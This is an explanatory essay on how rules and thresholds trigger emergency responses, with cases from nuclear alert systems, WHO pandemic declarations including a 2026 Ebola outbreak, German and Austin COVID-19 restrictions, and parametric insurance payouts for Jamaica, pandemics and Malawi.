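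The political scientist Scott Sagan studied these alerts and an earlier one in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985). In May 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, in Paris for a summit, asked for a quiet increase in readiness. The Joint Chiefs had to judge how large an increase he meant, and they ordered a worldwide alert that soon became public. Each alert level is a package of measures, so a leader who chooses a level for one purpose may also set off many measures they don't know about.

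Sagan worried more that each side's alert could prompt the other to raise its own. If one country sends its bombers into the air, the other sees a force that is harder to destroy and quicker to attack. It may then ready its own missiles to protect them. The first country detects those preparations, takes them as confirmation of its fears, and raises its alert level again. Each step may be a reasonable precaution. Sagan warned against treating the peaceful outcomes of 1962 and 1973 as proof that alerts are easy to control, because in both crises the Soviet Union had held back from matching the US nuclear alert and might not hold back again. He did not conclude that leaders should never use alerts.

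Alerts also raise the chance of accidents. Sagan's later book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) recounts that on October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway.

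### Waiting for a second sensor

A warning of missile attack leaves even less time than a reactor accident. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. US officers assess a warning in a series of conference calls that bring in more senior people at each stage. They look for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, a practice called *dual phenomenology*. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile or its warheads many minutes later, once they rise above the horizon.

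Combining satellites and radars helps because they are prone to different errors. Sunlight on clouds can resemble a rocket engine in satellite data, but it does not produce a radar echo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites report a false attack four times a year and radars twice, that the errors are independent, and that each falls in one of the year's 17,520 half-hour periods. Both would report a false attack in the same period about 4 × 2 ÷ 17,520 times a year, or once in 2,200 years.

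The calculation fails if both signals pass through the same faulty equipment. On November 9, 1979, data from a simulated attack got into the live warning system and appeared on US command displays as a massive Soviet strike. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none had detected missiles, and ended the alarm after about six minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays show varying numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had again detected no attack. A Senate report that year listed four false alarms in 18 months that had raised the readiness of bomber or missile crews.

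On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He had learned to expect far more than five missiles in a real attack, and he distrusted the new system. The system had probably registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

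His case is often used to argue for human judgement, and he did know something the computer did not take into account. But people hear about such decisions when they turn out well. The operators at Three Mile Island also overruled their instruments because of their training, and were wrong. In 1979 and 1980, officers relied less on intuition than on a procedure for checking the original sensors.

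Confirming an attack takes time. If radar detects missiles 12 minutes into a 30-minute flight, and officers take a few more minutes to assess the attack, the president may have less than 15 minutes to decide and send an order. A strict rule that two kinds of sensors must detect an attack could also miss a real one if one kind breaks down or an enemy destroys it.

### What a false alarm costs

A simple calculation explains why these rules leave different amounts of room for judgement. Let p be the chance that the emergency is real, H the harm that a response would prevent if it is, and C the cost of responding if it is not. Responding is worthwhile when

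p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + H).

If opening an emergency centre needlessly does 1 unit of harm and having it open in a real accident prevents 99, the plant should open it whenever the probability of a real accident is above 1 percent. A fixed rule suits this decision because a few extra minutes of thought rarely change the answer. If a needless evacuation does 30 units of harm and a necessary one prevents 70, officials should wait for a probability above 30 percent. Their judgement is more useful here because they may know about an ice storm or a hospital that cannot move its patients, provided someone is available to use that judgement. Fukushima shows the danger of relying on one official. A health authority, in contrast, usually has days to weigh such harms before it declares an emergency.

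Military alerts fit the formula less well because the response can change p. An alert may deter an attack, or it may make the other side expect one and strike first. A fixed threshold would allow a fast response and remove doubts about whether a leader would act, but an enemy could trigger it on purpose, and if both sides had one, each could trigger the other. A person can pause to consider how the other side will see the next step, but in the 1960 and 1962 alerts, subordinates carried out decisions in ways the leader did not intend.

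The Soviet Union tried to make nuclear launches faster without giving up human control. Its Perimeter system, in service from 1985, was a backup for ordering retaliation if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a small crew in a bunker could send the launch orders if leaders had already activated the system, sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and communication with the high command was lost. Leaders who trusted this backup had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, since retaliation no longer depended on their survival.

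## Declaring a health emergency and tightening restrictions

An epidemic usually takes weeks to grow, so a health authority has more time than a reactor's shift manager to decide whether it faces an emergency, but agreeing on what counts as one is harder. The World Health Organization (WHO) once ranked influenza outbreaks in phases based on how far a virus had spread. It can also declare an international emergency for any disease, using a legal test that contains no numbers. Both systems leave the response to national governments, and during the Covid-19 pandemic some governments tied domestic restrictions to the number of infections or hospital patients.

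### Six phases for influenza

In 2009, WHO used pandemic phases that ranged from a virus found only in animals to a worldwide pandemic. *How WHO measures a pandemic* (Medical Xpress, 2009) describes the early phases in plain language, and *WHO Pandemic Phases*, from the NNUH hospital in Norwich, England, gives WHO's wording for the later ones.

| Phase | Situation |
|---|---|
| 1 | No influenza virus circulating in animals is known to have infected people |
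| 2 | An animal virus has infected people in the past |
| 3 | A new virus causes occasional cases or small clusters but does not spread easily between people |
| 4 | The virus can cause sustained outbreaks among people |
| 5 | It is spreading between people in at least two countries in one WHO region |
| 6 | It is also causing community outbreaks in at least one country in another region |

WHO divides the world into six regions, so outbreaks in three countries could be enough for phase 6. The phases in the table don't depend on how ill the virus makes people.

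In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, soon known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and the United States. WHO moved to phase 4 on April 27 and to phase 5 two days later, but it did not declare phase 6 until June 11, when 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 cases. In the meantime, Britain, Japan and other members had asked WHO to consider severity before declaring phase 6. That would have changed the rule just as it was about to apply, and WHO kept the rule as it was. The day after the declaration, WHO (2009) called the virus moderate and explained that phase 6 "is not a sign the disease has grown more dangerous".

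Some governments had nevertheless made phase 6 a trigger for spending. Years earlier, Germany and other European countries had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect when WHO declared a pandemic. The contracts made sense because vaccine takes months to make, and governments that begin negotiating during a pandemic must compete for the same doses. But planners had in mind a severe virus such as H5N1 bird flu. Germany ordered 34 million doses, few people wanted them, and the German states later destroyed about 29 million. Researchers have since estimated that the 2009 virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, which is comparable to seasonal influenza, although more of the victims were young.

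Critics accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to justify the declaration. For more than six years its website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, and WHO removed that description in May 2009. But the criteria for phase 6 had never included deaths. Governments that relied on the description had signed vaccine contracts to prepare for a disaster, but the contracts took effect based on how widely the virus had spread.

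In March 2011, a review committee asked WHO to simplify its description of a pandemic and to assess severity, according to Medical Xpress (2013). WHO replaced the six phases with four in 2013: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. According to the new guidance, quoted in ASSET's *Pandemic (influenza)*, the phases "have been clearly uncoupled from risk management decisions and actions at the country level", and countries should rely on their own risk assessments. This prevents another mild pandemic from triggering purchases automatically, but anyone who wants an automatic response now has to find another trigger, as the World Bank did when it tied its pandemic bonds to counts of cases and deaths.

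### The legal test for an international emergency

WHO declared the 2009 outbreak a *public health emergency of international concern* on April 25, almost seven weeks before it declared phase 6. It was the first such declaration. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The regulations set no minimum number of cases, deaths or countries.

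The step before a declaration works more like an emergency action level at a nuclear plant. A government that detects an unusual outbreak must answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. For a few diseases, including smallpox and new subtypes of human influenza, even a single case must be reported.

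WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is an emergency. He consults the affected government and considers the scientific evidence, the risk of spread and the advice of an *emergency committee* of outside experts. He doesn't have to follow the committee's advice. If he and the government cannot agree within 48 hours, he can still declare an emergency after consulting the committee.

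A declaration leads to *temporary recommendations*, such as screening travellers as they leave an affected country. These are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A country may impose stricter measures than WHO recommends, but it needs scientific grounds. If the measures interfere significantly with international traffic, the country must also report them to WHO within 48 hours. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot punish it. The declaration is therefore an advisory trigger, but *A Lesson Not Learned* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), a legal analysis by Reza Khabook, notes that governments regularly cited the Covid-19 declaration in decrees and that courts considered it when judging whether restrictions were lawful.

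### From first alarm to declaration

The lack of a numerical threshold has allowed delays to vary widely. Each delay in the table starts on the day WHO received the first alert or the affected country announced the outbreak.

| Outbreak | First alarm | Declaration | Days | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | March 23, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 138 | Unanimous at its first meeting |
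| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) | August 1, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 350 | Advised against three times, then in favour |
| Covid-19 | December 31, 2019 | January 30, 2020 | 30 | Split on January 22 and 23, then in favour |
| Mpox | May 7, 2022 | July 23, 2022 | 77 | No consensus, with 9 against and 6 in favour |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | May 5, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | 12 | Met two days later and agreed |

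By the time the committee met in 2014, the three worst-affected countries and Nigeria had reported 1,711 Ebola cases and 932 deaths. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents showing that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June but worried that it would anger the affected governments, hurt their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. These are real drawbacks, but under the regulations a declaration depends only on whether the event is extraordinary, threatens other countries and may need a coordinated response. An independent panel that reviewed WHO's performance criticised the delay and proposed an intermediate level of alert.

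The committee on Covid-19 also wanted an option between declaring an emergency and not declaring one. In January 2020 several members thought it too early for a declaration "given its restrictive and binary nature". WHO declared an emergency a week later, after confirmed cases had risen from under 600 to about 7,800. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had asked for, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have made the declaration by January 22. But the panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because most governments did little even after the declaration. Many acted only in March, when WHO began calling the outbreak a pandemic, a word that had no legal effect under the regulations.

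With mpox in 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus made the declaration although most of the committee's members opposed it.

### A new tier at the top

WHO's members agreed on a set of amendments to the regulations in June 2024, and these took effect on September 19, 2025. They create a higher tier, the *pandemic emergency*, which the Director-General must consider whenever he declares an international emergency. The event must be caused by a communicable disease and meet four conditions together:

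1. It has spread widely to and within multiple countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid and enhanced international action involving the whole of government and society.

Unlike phase 6, the definition depends partly on how much harm the disease does. The words "at high risk" allow a declaration before the harm occurs, though the amendments set no threshold for that risk.

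Members rejected a proposal for an "early action alert", which would have covered events that fell short of an emergency but still needed WHO's recommendations. The panel on the 2014 epidemic had wanted something similar. The amendments added a level above the existing emergency, but the delays in 2014 and 2020 had come before officials declared an emergency at all.

The regulations attach nearly the same duties to both tiers. The difference may matter more for the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025. Under it, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. A WHO declaration would then determine where vaccine goes, as phase 6 did in 2009, but it would have to meet a stricter test.

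Eleven countries, including the United States, Canada, Germany and Italy, rejected the 2024 amendments. Seven of them did so because they first needed their parliaments' approval. If WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it will be using a category that these countries have not accepted.

### Ebola in 2026

The first test of the amended rules came eight months after they took effect. On May 5, 2026, WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the DRC's Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. The first 20 samples tested negative for Ebola (WHO, 2026) because the local laboratory was using a standard test designed for the more common Zaire species, and this outbreak was caused by another, Bundibugyo. The only laboratory in the country that could identify Bundibugyo was in Kinshasa, 1,700 kilometres away (Anderson, 2026). It confirmed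 the virus on May 15, three weeks after the first known patient fell ill. WHO staff suspected that the outbreak had begun about two months earlier.

Tedros declared an international emergency on May 17, when the DRC had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives his reasons under each part of the legal test. The event was extraordinary partly because eight of 13 samples from various places had tested positive, which pointed to a much larger outbreak than officials had detected, and because no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this virus. The disease had already crossed a border, since two people with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda, after travelling from the DRC. Containing it would take international coordination. Tedros found that the event did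 not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency.

No Director-General had ever declared an emergency before convening the committee. According to WHO (2026), Tedros said he had acted under Article 12 of the regulations, after consulting both countries' health ministers, because urgent action was needed. The article partly supports him, since under it the Director-General is to ask the committee about recommendations once he and the affected government agree that there is an emergency. But it also lists the committee's advice among the things he must consider in deciding whether there is one. This ambiguity had little practical importance here, because the committee met on May 19 and agreed with him on both points.

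His recommendations followed on May 22 and varied with each country's level of risk. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) asks the DRC and Uganda to trace contacts, isolate patients and screen departing travellers. It asks neighbouring countries to prepare laboratories and response teams, and all countries to report every three months on what they have done. It does not recommend suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers. Uganda had already postponed its annual Martyrs' Day celebrations, which can attract up to two million people.

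Several wealthy countries restricted travel against WHO's advice. Within days the United States banned entry for travellers from the DRC, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same countries for 90 days, citing the upcoming football World Cup. Both countries had rejected the amendments, and the United States had also left WHO. Canada still had to justify its measures, because that duty dates from the original 2005 regulations. Khabook argues that blanket bans are hard to reconcile with this duty, since studies of earlier outbreaks found that travel restrictions delay the spread of disease but do not prevent it. A government under pressure might reply that delay is worth having when no vaccine exists.

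The bans also raise the same problem as the houses on the flood plain. Countries want one another to report outbreaks early, and the regulations offer some assurance that reporting will not bring needless isolation. But once a government reports an outbreak, closing the border looks prudent to each of the other countries. A government that expects this has a reason to delay its next report.

The epidemic kept growing after the declaration. Confirmed cases in the DRC rose from 515 by June 6 (WHO, 2026) to 5,794 by August 26 (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026). When the committee met again on August 18, it praised Uganda for controlling transmission, with no new cases since July 16, but described the growth in the DRC as a "grave concern" (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). Tedros kept the emergency in place and again found that it was not a pandemic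 emergency. By November 3, the DRC had 10,668 confirmed cases and 5,198 deaths in eight of its 26 provinces, and Kenya and Nigeria had also reported cases (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026).

The committee met for the third time on November 17, and on November 25 Tedros renewed the emergency and issued new recommendations. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths by November 24. Neither Xinhua's report nor RTTNews' *WHO Updates Guidelines To Control Ebola Outbreak In DR Congo* (2026) mentions a move to the higher tier. WHO likely stayed below it because the four conditions must all be met and the first requires wide spread in multiple countries. The virus killed about half of its known victims, but most cases were in one country.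 In 2009 WHO gave its highest alert to a virus that was mild in most people, because it had spread so far.

The epidemic kept spreading despite the fast declaration. In the 2018 outbreak in the same part of the DRC, the declaration took 350 days, but the final count was about 3,470 cases, less than a third of the 2026 total. However, responders had an effective vaccine in 2018 but not in 2026. Fighting in Ituri also displaced more than 100,000 people and kept health workers away from patients. The epidemic might have been worse without the early declaration, but the case counts are not enough to tell.

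The declaration started the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an international effort to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of such a declaration. According to IPPS's *Day Zero* (2026), the mission counted May 17 as its first day, so the hundred days ended in late August. At the end of November, a treatment trial with more than 1,000 patients was perhaps three weeks from results, and vaccine trials had only recently begun, according to *Ebola Bundibugyo treatment and prevention trials could deliver results in three weeks* (2026). The mission has no penalties for missing its goal, and reaching it depends on research done before the declaration. In May the most promising vaccine candidate had no doses ready for a trial, and WHO expected production to take six to nine months.

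### Germany's emergency brake

A government can make a numerical threshold legally binding within its own country. Germany's 16 states control most public health measures, and on March 3, 2021, their leaders and Chancellor Angela Merkel agreed to reopen shops and other venues in steps. The agreement included an *emergency brake*, which would bring back the earlier restrictions in any region where the seven-day total of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row.

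The same leaders had set lower thresholds before. In May 2020 they set a brake at 50, roughly the highest rate at which they thought local health offices could trace every patient's contacts. In February 2021 they made a rate of 35 the condition for reopening shops. They settled on 100 three weeks later, when the public was tired of closures and the national rate was about 65 and rising.

Each state still had to write the brake into its own regulations, and several weakened it. Hamburg closed its shops again on March 20, soon after crossing the threshold. Brandenburg at first set the threshold for closing shops at 200. North Rhine-Westphalia let counties above 100 keep shops open to customers with a negative test, and Berlin also chose tests over closures. Testing may have been a reasonable substitute, but the leaders had agreed on closures, and each exception made it harder for other states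 to justify closing their own shops. On March 28 Merkel complained on television that some states were not applying the brake and said that the federal government might have to act.

Parliament then made the brake automatic. From April 24, a county that had been above 100 for three days in a row came under federal restrictions two days later, whatever its state government preferred. People could meet only one person from outside their household, and a curfew ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., with an exception until midnight for people exercising alone. Most shops could admit only customers with an appointment and a negative test, and above 150 they could only hand over goods ordered in advance. Above 165, most schools had to stop in-person teaching. The restrictions ended after five straight working days below the threshold, so a county hovering around 100 would not open and close every few days.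 The law used figures from the federal public health institute and expired on June 30.

The brake largely solved the compliance problem, because a state could no longer replace the agreed closures with something milder. Its effect on infections is less certain. The national rate peaked at about 170 in late April, fell below 100 in mid-May and was about 5 by the end of June. But statisticians at the University of Munich reported in May that each infected person was already infecting fewer than one other, on average, before the law took effect. Some states had tightened their own rules earlier, the weather was getting warmer, and about a quarter of the population had received a first vaccine dose. People may also have become more careful while parliament debated the law. The brake could still have sped up the decline or stopped counties from reopening too soon, but a national average cannot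 show whether it did.

The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the curfew, the contact limits and the school closures in November 2021, after they had expired. By then vaccination had weakened the link between infections and serious illness, and Germany was changing its indicator. That month the federal and state leaders agreed on new thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 hospital admissions per 100,000 residents in a week. Admissions were a closer measure of the harm officials feared, but hospitals often reported them late, so the latest published rate was too low at first and rose as the missing reports arrived. This is a serious fault in a number meant to trigger prompt action.

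### Hospital admissions in Austin

The same indicator was more useful in Austin, Texas, because the main hospital systems shared their admissions every day. Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, used it to design a trigger for stay-at-home orders. They simulated how the virus would spread through the city, how many patients would need beds and how an order would slow transmission, then searched for the thresholds that kept patients within hospital capacity with the fewest days of lockdown. Scientists use similar simulations to test fishing rules. If relaxing social distancing made infection six times as likely, the best strategy would require 135 days of lockdown by September 2021 and lead to an expected 2,929 deaths.

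A threshold of this kind must be far below the number that would fill the hospitals, because people admitted today caught the virus more than a week ago. Suppose that restrictions take 11 days to affect admissions and that, until then, admissions double every 10 days. If the city acts at 20 admissions a day, they will reach about 43 before they start to fall. If it acts at 70, they will reach about 150. If admissions double every five days instead, acting at 70 means they will reach about 320. The right threshold therefore depends on both how fast the epidemic is growing and how many beds are free.

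The city adapted the method into a five-stage scale based on the seven-day average of new admissions. In June 2020, the threshold was 20 a day for stage 4 and 70 for stage 5, the most severe. The average rose above 70 in July, but officials kept the city in stage 4 because admissions seemed to be levelling off. Admissions soon fell, so the override turned out well, although the officials' only evidence had been that the curve looked flatter. The city later changed the thresholds to 30 and 50.

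Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) compared the staged approach with other rules in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity with minimal closures*. In their simulations, France's thresholds, which depended on how full intensive care units were, and a widely used American guide to reopening schools and businesses did worse, either requiring more restrictions than necessary or tightening them too late to prevent a surge. The researchers assumed that the public would comply with each stage, which a city cannot guarantee.

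Austin's COVID-19 stages were mostly advice to residents and businesses, because the governor of Texas had barred cities from imposing closures stricter than the state's. The city moved to stage 5 on December 23, 2020, and the mayor and the county's chief executive ordered restaurants to stop dine-in service after 10:30 p.m. over the New Year weekend. The state sued, and the Texas Supreme Court blocked the order on January 1.

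## Paying out automatically after a disaster

When Austin's hospital admissions crossed the highest threshold, officials still had to order closures, and the state of Texas could block those orders in court. Governments can avoid that step when they insure themselves against hurricanes or droughts. They can buy contracts that pay a set sum once a physical measurement, such as a storm's air pressure, crosses a threshold. Nobody has to decide whether the disaster was bad enough, and whoever has to pay has little power to refuse. The main weakness is that a disaster can do great harm without the measurement reaching the threshold.

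### Money set aside before the storm

Under ordinary insurance, an adjuster inspects the damage and the insurer pays for the loss. This process can take months and leaves room for argument. *Parametric insurance* pays according to a physical index, regardless of the actual loss. A *catastrophe bond* funds such insurance with money investors provide in advance.

In 2024 the World Bank sold investors a $150 million bond and signed an insurance contract with Jamaica on matching terms. Jamaica pays the World Bank a premium, and investors receive extra interest for the risk. If no qualifying storm strikes before the bond matures, investors get all their money back. If one does, the World Bank pays Jamaica some or all of the $150 million, and investors lose that amount.

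The contract divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes. Each box has a threshold for *central pressure*, the air pressure at the middle of a storm, which is lower in stronger storms. A payment is due if a storm's centre enters a box while its central pressure is at or below that box's threshold. The payment starts at 30 percent of the bond and rises to 100 percent for the most intense storms. The US National Hurricane Center supplies the track and pressure readings, and AIR Worldwide, an independent firm acting as the *calculation agent*, applies the formula.

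This arrangement leaves little room for anyone to override the payout rule. The investors have already handed over their money and have no vote on whether to release it. Jamaica's government gains nothing by exaggerating the damage, because the formula does not include damage. The forecasters who measure the storm neither pay nor receive the money. But the same strict rule that prevents investors from refusing payment for bad reasons also prevents the calculation agent from helping a country ruined by a storm that was slightly too weak to trigger a payout.

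Investors also charge much more than the expected loss. According to Artemis, a data provider that tracks these bonds, the 2024 bond paid them a margin of 7 percent a year against an expected loss of 1.5 percent. On $150 million, that is $10.5 million a year for an expected payout of $2.25 million. Jamaica accepted these terms to have cash after a disaster without first finding a lender or donor.

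### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

In early July 2024, Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica. It caused about $200 million in damage and losses, or 1.1 percent of the country's GDP, and the prime minister declared the whole island a disaster area. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the storm had crossed six of the catastrophe bond's 19 boxes without its pressure falling to the required level in any of them. Its central pressure was 959 millibars near the coast and then rose as the storm weakened. The boxes on its path required 950 or less, according to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*. A neighbouring box required 960 or less.

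Conor Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl*, an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, that Jamaica's catastrophe bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres further north or its pressure had been 10 millibars lower. The Bretton Woods Project argued in *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) that the missing payout severely hampered the recovery. In an assessment, the V20, a group of climate-vulnerable countries, called for more flexible triggers.

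Meenan thinks the bond worked as intended. Its designers set it to pay for losses expected about once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was roughly the fifth most costly storm in 25 years, closer to a one-in-five-year event. The finance ministry had also said that it did not expect every storm to trigger every part of Jamaica's cover. Another Caribbean insurance policy paid $26.9 million, and a credit line offered up to $207 million more, which the government appears not to have used. This other money is weaker evidence for the bond's design, since Jamaica would have to repay anything it borrowed. The comparison of storm frequencies is persuasive, even though 25 years is a short record. But if Beryl was such a frequent kind of storm, a slightly more northerly track might have triggered a payment for a storm milder than the bond was meant to cover.

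Hurricane Melissa, the most extreme storm ever to make landfall in Jamaica, struck on October 28, 2025, with sustained winds of 295 kilometres an hour. The table combines dates from the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025), Bloomberg Law's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Has Now Triggered, Government Says* (2025) and CCRIF, which sells parametric insurance to Caribbean governments.

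| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 28 | Melissa makes landfall |
| October 31 | Jamaica's government announces that the bond has triggered, and CCRIF announces $70.8 million under a cyclone policy |
| November 6 | AIR Worldwide confirms that the full $150 million is due, and CCRIF confirms $21.1 million more under a rainfall policy |
| December 1 | The World Bank pays Jamaica the $150 million |

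The choice of data helped make this possible. Jamaica's contract uses the Hurricane Center's working file of each storm's position and pressure, which the center publishes as the storm moves. Some older bonds used a later version, which took weeks to appear and sometimes changed after forecasters had reanalysed the storm. The working file may be slightly less accurate, but it gives both sides an early answer that nobody is likely to revise. Bank supervisors, by contrast, relied on capital reports that weak banks later corrected, and the corrections moved those banks down several categories at once.

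The bond was only the top layer of Jamaica's cover. The government pays for frequent, mild disasters from reserve funds and draws on pre-arranged credit for larger ones. CCRIF's policies and the bond cover rarer, more severe storms. Because these layers have different triggers, a storm that narrowly misses one can still set off another, as Beryl did. According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa* (2026), Jamaica had up to $662 million available from these layers after Melissa, and the International Monetary Fund added $415 million in January. Together, this money covered about 9 percent of the $12.2 billion in damage and losses, and the bond alone covered just over 1 percent.

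Investors were still willing to back Jamaica after losing all their money. In May 2026 the World Bank sold a new bond that covers four hurricane seasons. World Bank (2026) reports that strong demand allowed it to raise $200 million, more than its initial target, and that 25 investors took part, up from 15 in 2024. The estimated chance of a payout in any year rose from 2.34 to 3.86 percent, while the margin fell slightly, to 6.75 percent. Jamaica may therefore have a better deal, but the comparison is uncertain because a different firm, Moody's RMS, estimated the new odds with its own model. Moody's RMS is also the new calculation agent. It has little discretion when a storm arrives because the contract sets the payment formula, but its model influenced what both sides thought the contract was worth.

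### Basis risk in numbers

*Basis risk* is the chance that an index-based payment does not match the actual loss. Suppose 100 storms pass near an island and 10 are severe. The index triggers a payment for seven of the severe storms and for two mild ones. The contract fails to pay for 30 percent of the severe storms (three of ten), and 22 percent of its payments (two of nine) are unneeded.

The island's finance minister might ask for a looser threshold after one of the missed storms. Suppose this would trigger payments for nine severe storms and nine mild ones, while a stricter threshold would trigger payments for only four severe storms and no mild ones. In the table, the island can afford cover that pays out $900 million over the 100 storms, split equally among the payments. For simplicity, the table leaves out the investors' margin.

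| Threshold | Severe storms paid | Missed events | Unneeded payments | Size of each payment | Total paid for severe storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 6 | 0 | $225 million | $900 million |
| Original | 7 | 3 | 2 | $100 million | $700 million |
| Loose | 9 | 1 | 9 | $50 million | $450 million |

The loose threshold nearly eliminates missed events, but it halves the payment for each severe storm. To keep the payment at $100 million, the island would have to buy twice as much cover. With the strict threshold, the island wastes nothing and gets a large sum after four storms, but it gets nothing after the other six. The better threshold depends on what the island can borrow or save for the storms the contract misses. Jamaica's strict bond makes more sense alongside its other layers than it would alone.

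Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, designers need an index that follows damage more closely. If a better index triggered payments for nine severe storms and no mild ones, the contract would still pay nine times, and the cover would cost as much as it did under the original threshold. Jamaica's separate rainfall policy is one attempt at this, since a slow, wet storm can cause bad floods without low central pressure.

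### The pandemic facility

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016 because money had been slow to arrive during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Its insurance, sold to investors the following year as bonds and similar contracts, was for the world's poorest countries. Donors paid the premiums. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a payment for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold together:

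- at least 250 cases in total
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- confirmed cases making up more than 20 percent of all reported cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- an exponential rise in cases in the eligible countries

The 12-week waiting period alone made a fast payment impossible. An outbreak that starts with 10 cases and doubles every week reaches about 41,000 cases in that time. The growth test added further delay because the calculation agent also needed data from the following week. Covid-19 first met that test in the two weeks beginning March 31, 2020. In mid-April, about 11 weeks after WHO declared an international emergency, AIR Worldwide reported that every condition had been met. On April 27 the facility divided $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64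 countries. The last of the money reached them at the end of September.

A longer list of conditions also makes it more likely that one of them is not met in a real disaster. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, counts seven conditions in the trigger. If each had a 90 percent chance of being met in a serious pandemic, and the chances were independent, all seven would be met less than half the time. In practice they tend to be met together, since a large outbreak usually causes deaths in several countries. Even so, Meenan warned that the insurance might easily not have paid for Covid-19 if reported case numbers had followed a slightly different path. A country that runs few tests reports few cases, so a condition based on case growth partly measures how much the country is testing.

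The designers had reasons to be cautious. Early case counts fluctuate, and 12 weeks of data give a steadier picture. Each added condition also makes a payment less likely, which lowers the price of the cover. Meenan doubts that investors demanded the growth test, because a complicated trigger is harder for them to price. The payout did exceed the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums. But the facility was meant to fund an early response, and 59 of the poorest countries had already reported cases by the time the trigger conditions were met.

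The facility also had a smaller cash window, whose steering body could approve grants case by case. The window gave $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, while the insurance, which paid by formula, gave nothing. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and it closed the facility the following year.

### The wrong maize in Malawi

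African Risk Capacity, an agency of the African Union, sells drought insurance to governments through an affiliated company. It cannot measure hunger directly, so it uses a computer model to estimate a drought's effects. The model uses satellite rainfall data to calculate whether a typical crop received enough water. It then uses information about poverty and farming to estimate how many people the shortfall will affect and what it would cost to help them. The insurer pays if the estimated cost exceeds a threshold in the contract.

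Malawi paid a $4.7 million premium for drought insurance for the 2015–16 season. The policy would pay up to $30 million if the model estimated that drought had affected more than 1.39 million people. A severe drought followed, and the president declared a state of emergency in April 2016. A government committee working with UN agencies found that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model estimated that drought had affected 20,594 people, so no payment was due.

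African Risk Capacity (2016) investigated the gap and found that the satellite data agreed with Malawi's own rain gauges, but the model assumed the wrong type of maize. The government and the insurer had set it up for maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but many farmers had switched to varieties that mature in 90 days. A dry spell at the wrong moment can ruin the faster-growing maize, while the slower-growing maize can recover if rain returns late in the season. When the insurer corrected the crop, the model's estimate rose to about two million people. The insurer issued an amended policy and announced a payment of $8.1 million in November 2016.

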